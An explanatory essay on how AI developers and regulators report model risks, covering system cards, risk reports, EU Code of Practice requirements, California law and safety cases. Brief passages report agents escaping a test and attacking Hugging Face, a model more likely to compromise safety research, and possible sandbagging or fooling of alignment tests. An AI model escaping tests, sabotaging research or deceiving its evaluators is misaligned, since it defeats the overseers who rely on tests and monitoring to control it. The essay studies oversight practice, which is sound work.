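# Formats for Safety and Security Reports on AI Models, from Written Documents to Machine-Readable Files and Notebooks

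## What safety and security reports are and who reads them

A safety and security report is a document or file in which an AI developer describes a model's risks, the tests the developer ran and the safeguards around the model. Developers of general-purpose models, which can be used for almost any task and include those behind ChatGPT and Claude, either publish these reports when they release a model or give them to a regulator. Most are long written documents, which developed from a much shorter format for simpler models. Some researchers would prefer fixed fields that software can read, or files that recompute the figures when a reader runs them. Whether either would be an improvement depends on what readers have to decide.

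### From model card to system card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone who releases a trained model should attach a record of one to two pages, called a model card. (People usually date the paper to 2019, because it was presented at a conference that January.) Researchers had found that commercial vision systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, and buyers had no way of learning this in advance. The card has nine sections. The first two identify the model and its intended uses, and the last two cover ethical questions and give users warnings and advice. The middle sections cover the performance measures, the training and test data, and the results. They also include a "factors" section, which lists whatever might make accuracy vary, such as the age or skin type of the person in a photograph, so that the card can give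 results for each group and for combinations of groups. The paper includes two example cards, one for a smile detector and one for a model that flags toxic comments. Each of these models does a single job, so readers mainly want to know how often it errs and on whom.

Ordinary model cards are still short. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counted about 1.2 million cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The median card was 238 words long, and about a third of the models had no card.

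In 2022 Meta argued that a product usually chains several models together with other software, so a card for each model does not describe the product people use. It called its alternative a system card. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) similarly argues that risk arises in the whole system of data, model and product. According to NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a chapter in a report by the US government's telecommunications agency, a system card can show step by step how a system turns an input into, for example, a ranking. OpenAI used the name a little differently in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 System Card* covered the dangers of one large language model, including false but convincing text and advice on illicit acts, and the steps the company took before release. The card follows the appendix in OpenAI's (2023) technical report on the model.

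From there the documents grew quickly. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) counted 6 pages of assessment in Anthropic's June 2024 card for Claude 3.5 and more than 200 pages in its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. In between, Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, put the card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 at 120 pages, nearly three times the length of its predecessor. The contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June, runs to page 316. These counts do not all measure the same thing.

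Most of the June card covers topics that the 2019 format had no section for. The alignment assessment, which examines whether the model behaves in ways its developer did not intend, takes up about 119 pages. Capability scores take up about 56 more. The section on cyberattacks, a risk that governments watch closely, takes up 12.

### Risk reports and regulatory filings

A system card covers one release, whereas a risk report, at least as Anthropic uses the term, assesses the risks from a company's models as of a given date. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it has released anything. The report covers every model available to the public on a stated date, and any internal models that Anthropic judges could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already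 reported on. The first under this policy, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), discusses security and safeguards as well as the models, and gives each type of catastrophe an overall risk rating, such as "very low but not negligible" for sabotage by a model inside an organisation. Anthropic acknowledges that its risk reports and system cards share much content, but the risk report also judges whether the benefits of carrying on justify the risks.

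A regulatory filing goes to an authority, and the public may never see it. For example, companies that have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice give a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises such models. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers send details of training runs only to government, but share test results, incidents and evidence of dangerous capabilities with other developers and independent experts too. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose a government database in which developers must enter a model before they deploy it. Anthropic uses separate documents for legal duties that go beyond its risk reports. A regulator may therefore still have information that is missing from a public report.

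### Four readers and what they need

Mitchell and colleagues listed seven kinds of reader, from machine-learning practitioners to the people affected by a model's decisions. Four kinds matter most for reports on dangerous capabilities, and they read these reports to make different decisions.

A regulator has to accept the developer's conclusion, question it or intervene. For example, Kolt and colleagues suggest that if a report revealed new cyber or biological capabilities, national security experts in government could propose further tests or new controls. To choose among these responses, the regulator needs a complete report, meaning one that includes every fact that could change the decision. Developers have a good deal of freedom to leave such facts out. Even the 2019 format allowed for training data that a developer could not disclose, and NTIA shows how much the detail under the same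 heading can vary. Meta's card for its LLaMA model gave the share of training data from each source, including 4.5% from GitHub. The card for Llama 2 mentioned only a "new mix of data from publicly available sources". A reader of the later card cannot tell whether Meta had a technical reason for the change or preferred not to give the breakdown.

A company that wants to build on a model must decide whether to use it, for what, and with which protections of its own. It often reads several reports side by side, so it needs them to be comparable, with the same quantities measured in the same way under the same names. Comparison can be hard even within one document. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model in two configurations. Anthropic offers Mythos 5, without the safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, to a small number of vetted partners. Fable 5 is available to everyone, and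 when its filters detect a cyberattack request, an older and weaker model answers instead. The system card labels which configuration each result belongs to, but a Fable 5 customer who overlooked the label on a Mythos 5 cyber score would mistake it for a Fable 5 result.

Outside researchers ask whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusions, so they need a report they can check. They may be able to recompute a percentage from raw results, repeat the whole test, or only follow the reasoning. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the card's strongest results because these depend on internal test software, very large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic does not offer to customers. Simula saw similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and credited Anthropic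 with disclosing more than they do on some points. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced models, used non-public material to help it review the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was "very low". This objection concerns the reasoning from the evidence, so correct figures alone would not answer it.

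Journalists decide what to tell the public, and citizens decide whom to trust and what to ask of their governments. Both need a report that is *understandable* without months of training. Two articles on Anthropic's second risk report, from August 2026, emphasized different findings. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* took its headline from another finding in the report. Both are fair readings, but a citizen who saw only the first article would get a different idea of what had gone wrong than one who saw only the second.

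Developers also choose what to emphasize in their reports. The June system card includes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Simula says the test found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, and complains that Anthropic disclosed this "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". Others doubt that the format serves laypeople. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) relays the concern that model cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects, and researchers at Berkeley raised a similar concern with NTIA about long system cards.

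All four readers need the report to be current, since developers change models and safeguards after release. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers confirm or update their registry entries twice a year. Anthropic's policy allows at most 30 days between a risk report's coverage date and its publication. Readers also need to know about corrections. On June 25, sixteen days after publication, Anthropic changed the alignment risk in its system card's summary from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the card. Someone who had kept the first version would have seen "low" in both that summary and the August risk report, and could easily have missed that the estimate had risen from "very low".

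A "useful" report can mean one that is complete, comparable, checkable, understandable or current, and improving one of these qualities can worsen another. Adding pages can make a report more complete for a regulator but gives a journalist more to read. NTIA proposes disclosing in layers, with a short standard summary on top and technical detail underneath for those who want it. Secrecy is harder to resolve, because details that help a regulator may also help an attacker or a competitor, and the public cannot fully check a report if the developer has removed them. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report only if the report also covers a model that can largely automate AI research, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as a very high bar.

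### Three formats

The usual format is prose, meaning sentences, tables and charts for a person to read. A PDF counts as prose even though a computer can open it, because software that finds "30%" in the file still has to interpret the surrounding words to determine what the figure is a percentage of.

A machine-readable report puts each fact into a fixed, labelled field, for example "tasks attempted: 40". A schema specifies which fields exist and what each may contain, so a program can collect the same value from a hundred reports without interpreting sentences. Hugging Face already uses both machine-readable and written formats. Its models have short, structured metadata, and many also have a card, which can contain more but, as *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* points out, is far less standardised.

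An executable report includes data and the code that calculates the report's figures from it. Readers can run the code to check the figures. The best-known kind is the notebook, a file that combines text, code and results. Running a notebook does not repeat the test, which would require access to the model.

A developer can use more than one format. In its survey of earlier work, *MetaGAI* (2026) describes interactive and machine-readable versions as extensions of the model card. No format guarantees honest reporting, because a developer can type a wrong number into a field as easily as into a sentence.

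### An invented test result

A small example makes the differences easier to see. The developer, the model and all the numbers in it are invented.

The developer gives its model 40 cyberattack tasks, such as breaking into a practice server. The model solves 12 and fails 28, including 8 that it refuses to carry out. The developer will release the model only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is below 50%. A confidence interval is a range around the measured rate that allows for luck in the choice of tasks, since a different 40 might have produced 9 successes, or 15. If the developer drew many fresh sets of tasks and calculated an interval from each, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true rate.

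In its written report the developer gives all this one sentence: "the model solved 30% of tasks, below our threshold". The percentage is correct.

A regulator reading the sentence cannot tell whether the developer followed its own rule. The rule concerns the upper end of the interval, but the sentence omits that figure, the threshold, and the number of tasks, without which nobody can calculate the upper end. Both 3 successes in 10 tasks and 300 in 1,000 make 30%, but the upper end is above 50% in the first case, by any of the usual formulas, and far below 50% in the second.

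The company that wants to build on the model cannot see the refusals, because the developer has counted them as failures. A refusal shows that the model held back, but it is little evidence of whether the model could have done the task. If the company retrains the model for its own purposes, or an attacker finds a wording that gets past the refusals, the model may succeed at some of those 8 tasks. The count is also bad news for a company that was relying on refusals to protect its product, because the model went along with the other 32 requests.

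An outside researcher would want to see the tasks and know how many attempts the model had at each and which tools it could use. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort a tester makes to bring out a model's full ability. If the model had only one attempt at each task and no tools, its 28 failures may reflect the test more than the model's ability. The researcher has no record of the runs to check whether this happened.

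A journalist would find the sentence reassuring, perhaps rightly. But she cannot tell from it whether the 12 solved tasks were classroom exercises or attacks that would work on a hospital, why the developer set its threshold at 50%, or whether it tested the version of the model that it sells today.

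## What the rules require a report to contain

The European Union specifies in detail what a safety report must contain. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with *systemic risk*, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The Act states these duties in general terms, and the EU Code turns them into commitments that a company can follow step by step. In July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged the Code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models.

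Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, though it isn't conclusive proof. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), this takes less paperwork and gives more legal certainty than showing compliance another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta does not appear on the Commission's list. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act and tell the AI Office how they intend to do so.

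The independent experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would have these duties, according to their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. But the Act presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the chairs warned that hundreds of models might pass that mark within a few years. Officials can read ten reports in full, but with several hundred they would need a format that lets them sort and compare reports.

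### The model and the reasons for releasing it

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, devotes Commitment 7 of its safety chapter to the Safety and Security Model Report. Each signatory has a Framework, a standing document on how it assesses risks and which risks it accepts. The Model Report applies the Framework to a particular model, or to several if readers could not understand the assessment of one without the others.

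Under Measure 7.1, the developer explains in outline how the model works, how it trained the model, and what the model can do and tends to do. It describes each version on the market or in use, and how the versions differ in their risks and safeguards. It also specifies how it intends the model to behave. This covers the principles the model should follow, how it should rank them, the topics on which it should refuse, and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation starts).

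The developer must also describe how people use the model, including any use in building, supervising or testing other models, so the report covers some internal use. However, Commitment 7 ties the Model Report to placing a model on the market, so it does not require a separate report to the AI Office on a model that stays inside the company. The closest substitute is a passage in the reports on models already on the market, where the developer outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, how future versions may differ, and what new safeguards it intends to add.

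Measure 7.2 requires the developer to justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, including how much safety margin it has allowed. The developer must also describe how it decided to go ahead, and whether governments, independent evaluators or other outsiders influenced the decision. Finally, it must name the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. This may be the most useful item on the list for a regulator, because if one of those conditions comes about, the AI Office can quote the developer's own words when it asks for a new assessment.

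The invented developer, whose model solved 12 of 40 cyberattack tasks (30%), would have to explain why it set its limit at 50%. It would also have to disclose that it compares this limit with the upper end of the confidence interval rather than with the 30%, since that choice provides its safety margin. The conditions it lists ought to include someone finding a wording that gets past the model's refusals.

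### Results, methods and samples

Most of the evidence comes under Measure 7.3, which requires the developer to describe how it looked for systemic risks, how each might lead to harm, and how large it estimates each to be. Every signatory must consider certain risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and loss of control over a model.

The Code requires the developer to report all evaluation results relevant to understanding these risks, along with the tasks, scoring method and elicitation method. The developer must compare scores across model versions and test settings, and with human performance where it has a human baseline. It must also compare the model's risk when safeguards are working to its risk when fully elicited.

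In the invented test, these rules would make the developer disclose much of what the one-sentence summary omitted. It would have to describe its tasks, state that it scored the 8 refusals as failures, and explain how it tried to get the model's best performance. It would also have to consider what the model could do if it stopped refusing. But Commitment 7 does not mention confidence intervals, and the Code's glossary mentions large samples and statistical significance only as examples of how a developer may show that a result is sound. A developer could therefore describe its test thoroughly and still leave the regulator to calculate the upper end of the interval.

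The developer must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that others can interpret the results independently. In a cyberattack test, a sample might be a *trajectory*, the record of what the model did while it attempted one task. Random selection is meant to stop a developer from showing only its most flattering runs, although five runs out of 40 could easily miss every run in which the model refused. If a particular trajectory matters for understanding a risk, the developer must supply it too, and the AI Office can ask for a larger random sample later.

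Measure 7.3 also requires the developer to describe each safeguard and its limitations, for example that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to spot. On security, the developer must state which attackers it aims to keep out and how its protections do this. The Code defines one class of attacker as an outside group roughly comparable to ten experienced security professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A regulator can test a claim to keep out such a group more easily than a general assurance that the model is secure.

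Measure 7.4 requires the developer to include any available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, meaning people or firms with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The developer must explain its choice of independent evaluator or, if none took part, show that one of the Code's exceptions applied. An outside report may exist without appearing in the Model Report, because evaluators control whether to publish their findings and existing confidentiality obligations still hold.

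The developer must also state what access and resources the evaluators had, or arrange for the evaluators to give the AI Office this information directly. Access and resources affect how much weight a reader should give the findings. An evaluator with two days and a model that refuses most requests will probably find less than one with a month and a version without safeguards.

### Updates and delivery

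Measure 7.5 covers information that could matter beyond the model being reported on. For example, a developer might have found a new way to improve capabilities, or a technique that makes it easier to spread training over many sites. It might also have noticed that its model's written reasoning has become harder for people to follow, which would weaken any safeguard that depends on reading it.

Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. The Code's examples include a serious incident, a near miss, new tools for the model, and better evaluation methods that show the earlier assessment was inaccurate. Before releasing a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish a new assessment and update the report. It must also update reports on its most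 capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model is less than a month away, or the model counts as no riskier than one already judged safe. Each update includes a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the report has changed. A changelog would help readers notice quiet corrections like the one in Anthropic's June system card.

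Measure 7.7 requires a developer to give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, and to an updated version within five business days of approving it internally. The Code sets aside no time for officials to read the report before the launch. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can deliver the report up to 15 business days late, but it must promptly send an interim report with the information required by Measures 7.2 and 7.5. For up to three weeks, officials may therefore have the developer's reasons for releasing the model but not the evaluation results those reasons depend on.

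The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security laws that apply to the developer require them. Developers may not remove anything to protect commercial secrets. The national security exception could matter a good deal, because most leading developers are American and the details that US law might bar them from sharing with a foreign authority could be among the most sensitive in the report.

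Small and mid-sized companies may include less detail to the extent that their size and capacity make this necessary, but the Code does not say which parts they may shorten. The allowance is easy to justify, as a small developer may have no staff to spare for a report of several hundred pages. But a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's, and shorter reports may leave the AI Office knowing least about the developers with the fewest people working on safety.

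### What the public receives

Under Measure 10.2, signatories must publish a summary of the Model Report "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". Signatories judge whether publication is necessary, and they need not publish anything for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The summary must contain high-level descriptions of the risk assessment's results and of the safeguards, but signatories may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

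These requirements are much looser than those for the full report. The invented developer's one-sentence summary would arguably pass as a high-level description of a result. The regulator would have the tasks, the scoring and the samples, while the journalist and the company that wants to build on the model might learn little new.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish transparency reports and a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the reports summarise a model's capabilities and intended uses, the results of risk assessments, third-party evaluations, and mitigations. The framework must explain how developers manage catastrophic risks, including those from using their models internally. Goodwin's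 *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 are state laws in the same field.

The Californian topics overlap heavily with Commitment 7, but the law firm's list has no equivalent of the five random samples or the conditions under which the developer's justification would fail. A published system card could cover most of the Californian topics, but it would probably not be enough for a Model Report unless it also included the samples, the forward-looking passage and the details that developers prefer to keep private.

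Some information also goes to the state. According to *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, reports on critical safety incidents go to the Office of Emergency Services. Latham & Watkins add that developers submit rolling summaries of their internal assessments of catastrophic risk. These submissions can reach officials between releases, whereas a Model Report first appears when a product is released.

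### Topics in some documents, forms in others

Commitment 7 lists what the report must contain but does not prescribe a file format, length, order of headings or template. Its wording would allow a signatory to send a PDF, a set of labelled fields or a notebook. In practice the wording favours prose, because most items call for a "description", an "explanation" or a "justification". Only a few items, such as version numbers, dates and samples, would fit easily into a database.

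The Code covers evaluation code and data outside Commitment 7. Evaluations are supposed to be reproducible, and the glossary defines reproducibility as the ability to get consistent results with the same inputs, code and conditions. A developer can show this, for example, by releasing evaluation data and code securely to the AI Office, by having an independent third party successfully reproduce the results, or by using publicly available tools. The Code therefore supports filing an executable report, but a developer could file a PDF and meet the requirement another way.

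Signatories must also keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years, and give them to the AI Office on request. They must keep track of their key decisions, but the records do not have to be in one medium or place, so an official tracing a decision might have to wait for the developer to assemble them.

The Code's transparency chapter, which applies to general-purpose models whether or not they carry systemic risk, does include a form. Developers can fill in this Model Documentation Form as a Word file, but it was not designed for safety results. The transparency chapter leaves documentation specific to systemic risk to the safety chapter, according to a copy published under the Italian title *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (European Commission, 2025).

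The EU is willing to require fixed formats, though it has not written one into Commitment 7. Certain users of high-risk AI systems must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, and the Commission is preparing a template for that assessment. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that these users will have to use the template once it is final, and that the Commission plans to turn it into an automated online tool. The AI Act also requires AI-generated content to be marked in a machine-readable format, as Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* explains.

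Serious incidents come closest to a fixed record within the safety chapter. A signatory must report nine numbered items:

1. when the incident started and ended
2. the harm, and who suffered it
3. the chain of events
4. the model involved
5. the material that shows the model's part in the incident
6. the developer's response
7. what it recommends that the authorities do
8. a root cause analysis
9. any related patterns from its monitoring, such as near misses

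The first seven go into an initial report. The developer has two days to send it after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. If it lacks any of the information, it must say so in the report. This rule is worth having in any format, because readers can then tell whether the developer lacked a fact or left it out.

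A form is easier to write for incidents than for Model Reports, because every incident has a start date and involves a model, while two developers may have different reasons for thinking their models safe. Parts of the Model Report would still fit into fields, such as the number of tasks, the number of refusals and the version tested.

The AI Office could add a template without rewriting the Code, since the drafting chairs recommended that it give continuing guidance on how to comply. The Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories that the AI Office chairs, could discuss the template. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, participants at the 17 July 2026 meeting discussed other safety questions, including how to monitor models after release and clauses that let a developer advance its models' capabilities because a competitor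 has released a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office said that developers should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.

### Filing and enforcement since August 2026

Developers must send Model Reports through EU SEND, which also receives frameworks and reports of serious incidents. In its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission says the platform protects the confidentiality, integrity and authenticity of submissions. The Commission refers to an explanatory notice about a "template" for submissions, but does not specify there whether the template concerns the contents of a Model Report.

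Developers of new general-purpose models have had to comply with the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. On 2 August 2026, it gained the power to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

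The AI Office began by formally requesting information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In such requests, the AI Office must warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate a model itself.

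Measure 7.4 already covers outside evaluation, so a signatory's Model Report should contain some of the answers to the AI Office's questions. The Office may have asked anyway because it found the reports inadequate, or because it preferred to ask signatories and non-signatories the same questions. We cannot tell which from the requests alone.

In July a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached other organisations' systems during tests. By September the Commission's tone was sharper. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who said on 11 September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that in extreme cases the Commission could withdraw or recall a model.

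It is less clear whether the Act applies to accidents in testing. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Specialists therefore doubted that it covered these incidents. A Commission official thought it could apply if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market. As of October, the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty.

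On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. A standard record with a field for location would make such a count easier. But Virkkunen also said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, and a developer cannot record an incident it has not noticed.

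Uuk writes that the Commission also asked how the two companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Measure 7.5 gives a loss of legible reasoning as an example of what a Model Report should disclose, so the AI Office could also compare the answers on monitoring with what a signatory has filed.

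Virkkunen's remarks confirm that developers have filed incident reports, but they do not show which companies have filed Model Reports or how complete those are. The public cannot work this out from company websites either, because developers may send their reports to the AI Office through either a public link or the confidential channel, and Measure 10.2 does not require a public summary in every case.

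## The case for a written argument

The EU Code calls mostly for explanation, and some safety researchers agree with that emphasis. In their view, a developer reports on a model to justify a decision, such as releasing it or continuing to train it. Test scores alone cannot do this, because the developer still has to argue that the test resembled the real danger, that it brought out what the model can do, and that the remaining risk is acceptable. If the developer leaves this reasoning out, readers have to guess at it, and a regulator who disagrees with the decision has nothing specific to object to. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that writing out the argument makes developers test their own risk assessment and helps outsiders find gaps in it.

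### What a safety case contains

Such an argument usually takes the form of a safety case, which Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced in 1965. Safety cases later spread to other fields, including cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

A safety case starts from a top claim that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Sub-claims break this into smaller statements that someone could check. Each sub-claim has evidence, such as test results or records of how engineers built the system. The argument explains why the evidence supports each sub-claim and why the sub-claims together establish the top claim. A good case also states the conditions that would invalidate it, as Measure 7.2 of the Code requires, so that people know when to reassess it.

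Engineers often draw the case as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), rectangles hold claims, parallelograms hold the reasoning that splits a claim into parts, and circles point to evidence. A small diamond marks a claim that still needs support. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments an AI developer can make into four types. The developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the controls around it are strong enough to prevent one, or that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one. For much more advanced systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers. Inability is the easiest to support with tests, but the argument stops working as models improve. In 2024 Anthropic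 sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model already past this point, whose developers could not rule out that it was capable of causing a catastrophe or of deliberately doing badly in tests.

### From 12 solved tasks to a release

The hypothetical developer could make a kind of inability argument, even though its model solved 12 of the 40 cyberattack tasks. Its top claim would be that releasing the model to the public with its current safeguards creates no unacceptable risk of serious cyberattacks. It might argue that a model must solve at least half of such tasks to help attackers much, and that this model solves fewer even at its best. That argument needs at least five sub-claims.

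| Sub-claim | Evidence that would support it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Rate:** the model's success rate on such tasks is below 50% | 12 successes in 40 tasks, with the confidence interval | A scoring error, or a higher rate in a larger test |
| **Full ability:** the test brought out the best the model can do | Records of tools and attempts, and a run on a version trained not to refuse | A wording that gets past the refusals, or signs that the model held back |
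| **Realism:** the tasks are a fair guide to real attacks | Security experts' comparison of the tasks with known attacks | A real attack by the model that is harder than tasks it failed |
| **Limit:** a model below 50% gives attackers little extra help | A trial of attackers working with and without the model | Criminals using the model on targets they could not attack before |
| **Same model:** the public gets the version that the developer tested | Version records and a list of safeguards | New tools, further training or a weaker filter |

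A results table supplies evidence only for the rate. The upper end of the interval is about 45% by the Wilson formula, a common way to calculate it, so the developer has met its own rule. If the model had also solved two of the eight tasks it refused, the rate would be 35% and the upper end just over 50%, and the developer would not have met the rule. If the developer had left out the refusals and counted 12 successes in 32 tasks, the upper end would be about 55%. The decision therefore depends on whether the test brought out the model's full ability, which the table does not show.

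The limit is even harder to defend, because test data can't show that 50% is the right number. The developer needs evidence about how much the model helps attackers, and then has to judge how much extra danger is tolerable. The developer has to defend all five sub-claims even for a model that passed, because it was already relying on them when it wrote "below our threshold".

### Anthropic's numbered claims

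Anthropic presents the sabotage argument in its February 2026 risk report as numbered claims, each with supporting evidence. Claim 1 covers what to expect before any testing, based on experience with earlier models, training incentives, and how hard it would be to produce a coherently or subtly misaligned model. Claim 2 rests on the alignment assessment, in which Anthropic found no dangerous, coherent goals of the model's own and only limited misalignment in particular contexts.

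Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 follows the same pattern. Its Claim 3 is that the model could not have undermined the alignment assessment, partly because it is unreliable on complex tasks. Without Claim 3, Claim 2 would have little support, since a model that could fool its testers might have passed the assessment by doing so. Claim 3 is also the claim most likely to fail for later models, which tend to be more reliable on complex tasks, so readers of the next model's report would know to check it first.

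Specific claims are also easier to correct. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Three days later, it clarified that its red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat a system) had covered one key component of its monitoring rather than the full system. Someone who had read only the original could easily have overestimated the monitoring. According to Axios, Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its misalignment rating in August, so it does revise its conclusions when events count against them.

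### OpenAI's guidelines for training

Anthropic's reports mostly concern finished models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post from 28 September 2026, proposes that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each rise in capability brings new complexity.

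The guidelines cover technical safeguards, how the company runs training, and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of the safeguards, such as tamper-proof records of what agents do and alerts that can pause a run automatically. A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives more detail on the decision. Someone other than the case's author must look for flaws in the case and estimate the risk independently in a written dissent, and the training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If a new finding, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company must immediately activate a plan to pause all affected runs. This is a good use of defeating conditions, because staff will have decided what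 to do before they are under pressure to carry on.

However, the guidelines mostly list good practices. A developer could secure its test environments, keep its records and monitor its agents without showing that these measures together make a run safe enough. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI blogger thezvi thinks full adoption would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice, but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI.

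The September guidelines also left out deployment. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced. It also said a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and again before it reaches the public.

### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues come from safety assurance, the engineering field that developed safety cases, and they think AI developers use the term without following enough of the method. They mainly object that developers build a model, test it, and call the result a safety case when they find nothing bad enough to stop them. Aircraft makers run tests too, but they also rely on evidence of careful decisions throughout the design. A proper safety case begins before development and continues until the system goes out of use.

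The complaint also applies to the invented developer, whose five sub-claims all concern the finished model. None covers whether the developer kept attack code out of the training data, or whether anyone considered the danger before training began.

British safety regulation also uses a stricter test than a fixed limit. Developers must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them further unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under that principle, the invented developer could not stop at "below 50%" and should add a cheap filter if it would block most of the attacks the model can carry out.

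Feakins and colleagues find mistakes in notation as well. In one template for a cyberattack case, evidence sits directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel attacks, with no argument to connect them. The invented developer also gives no argument when it goes from "30%" to "release".

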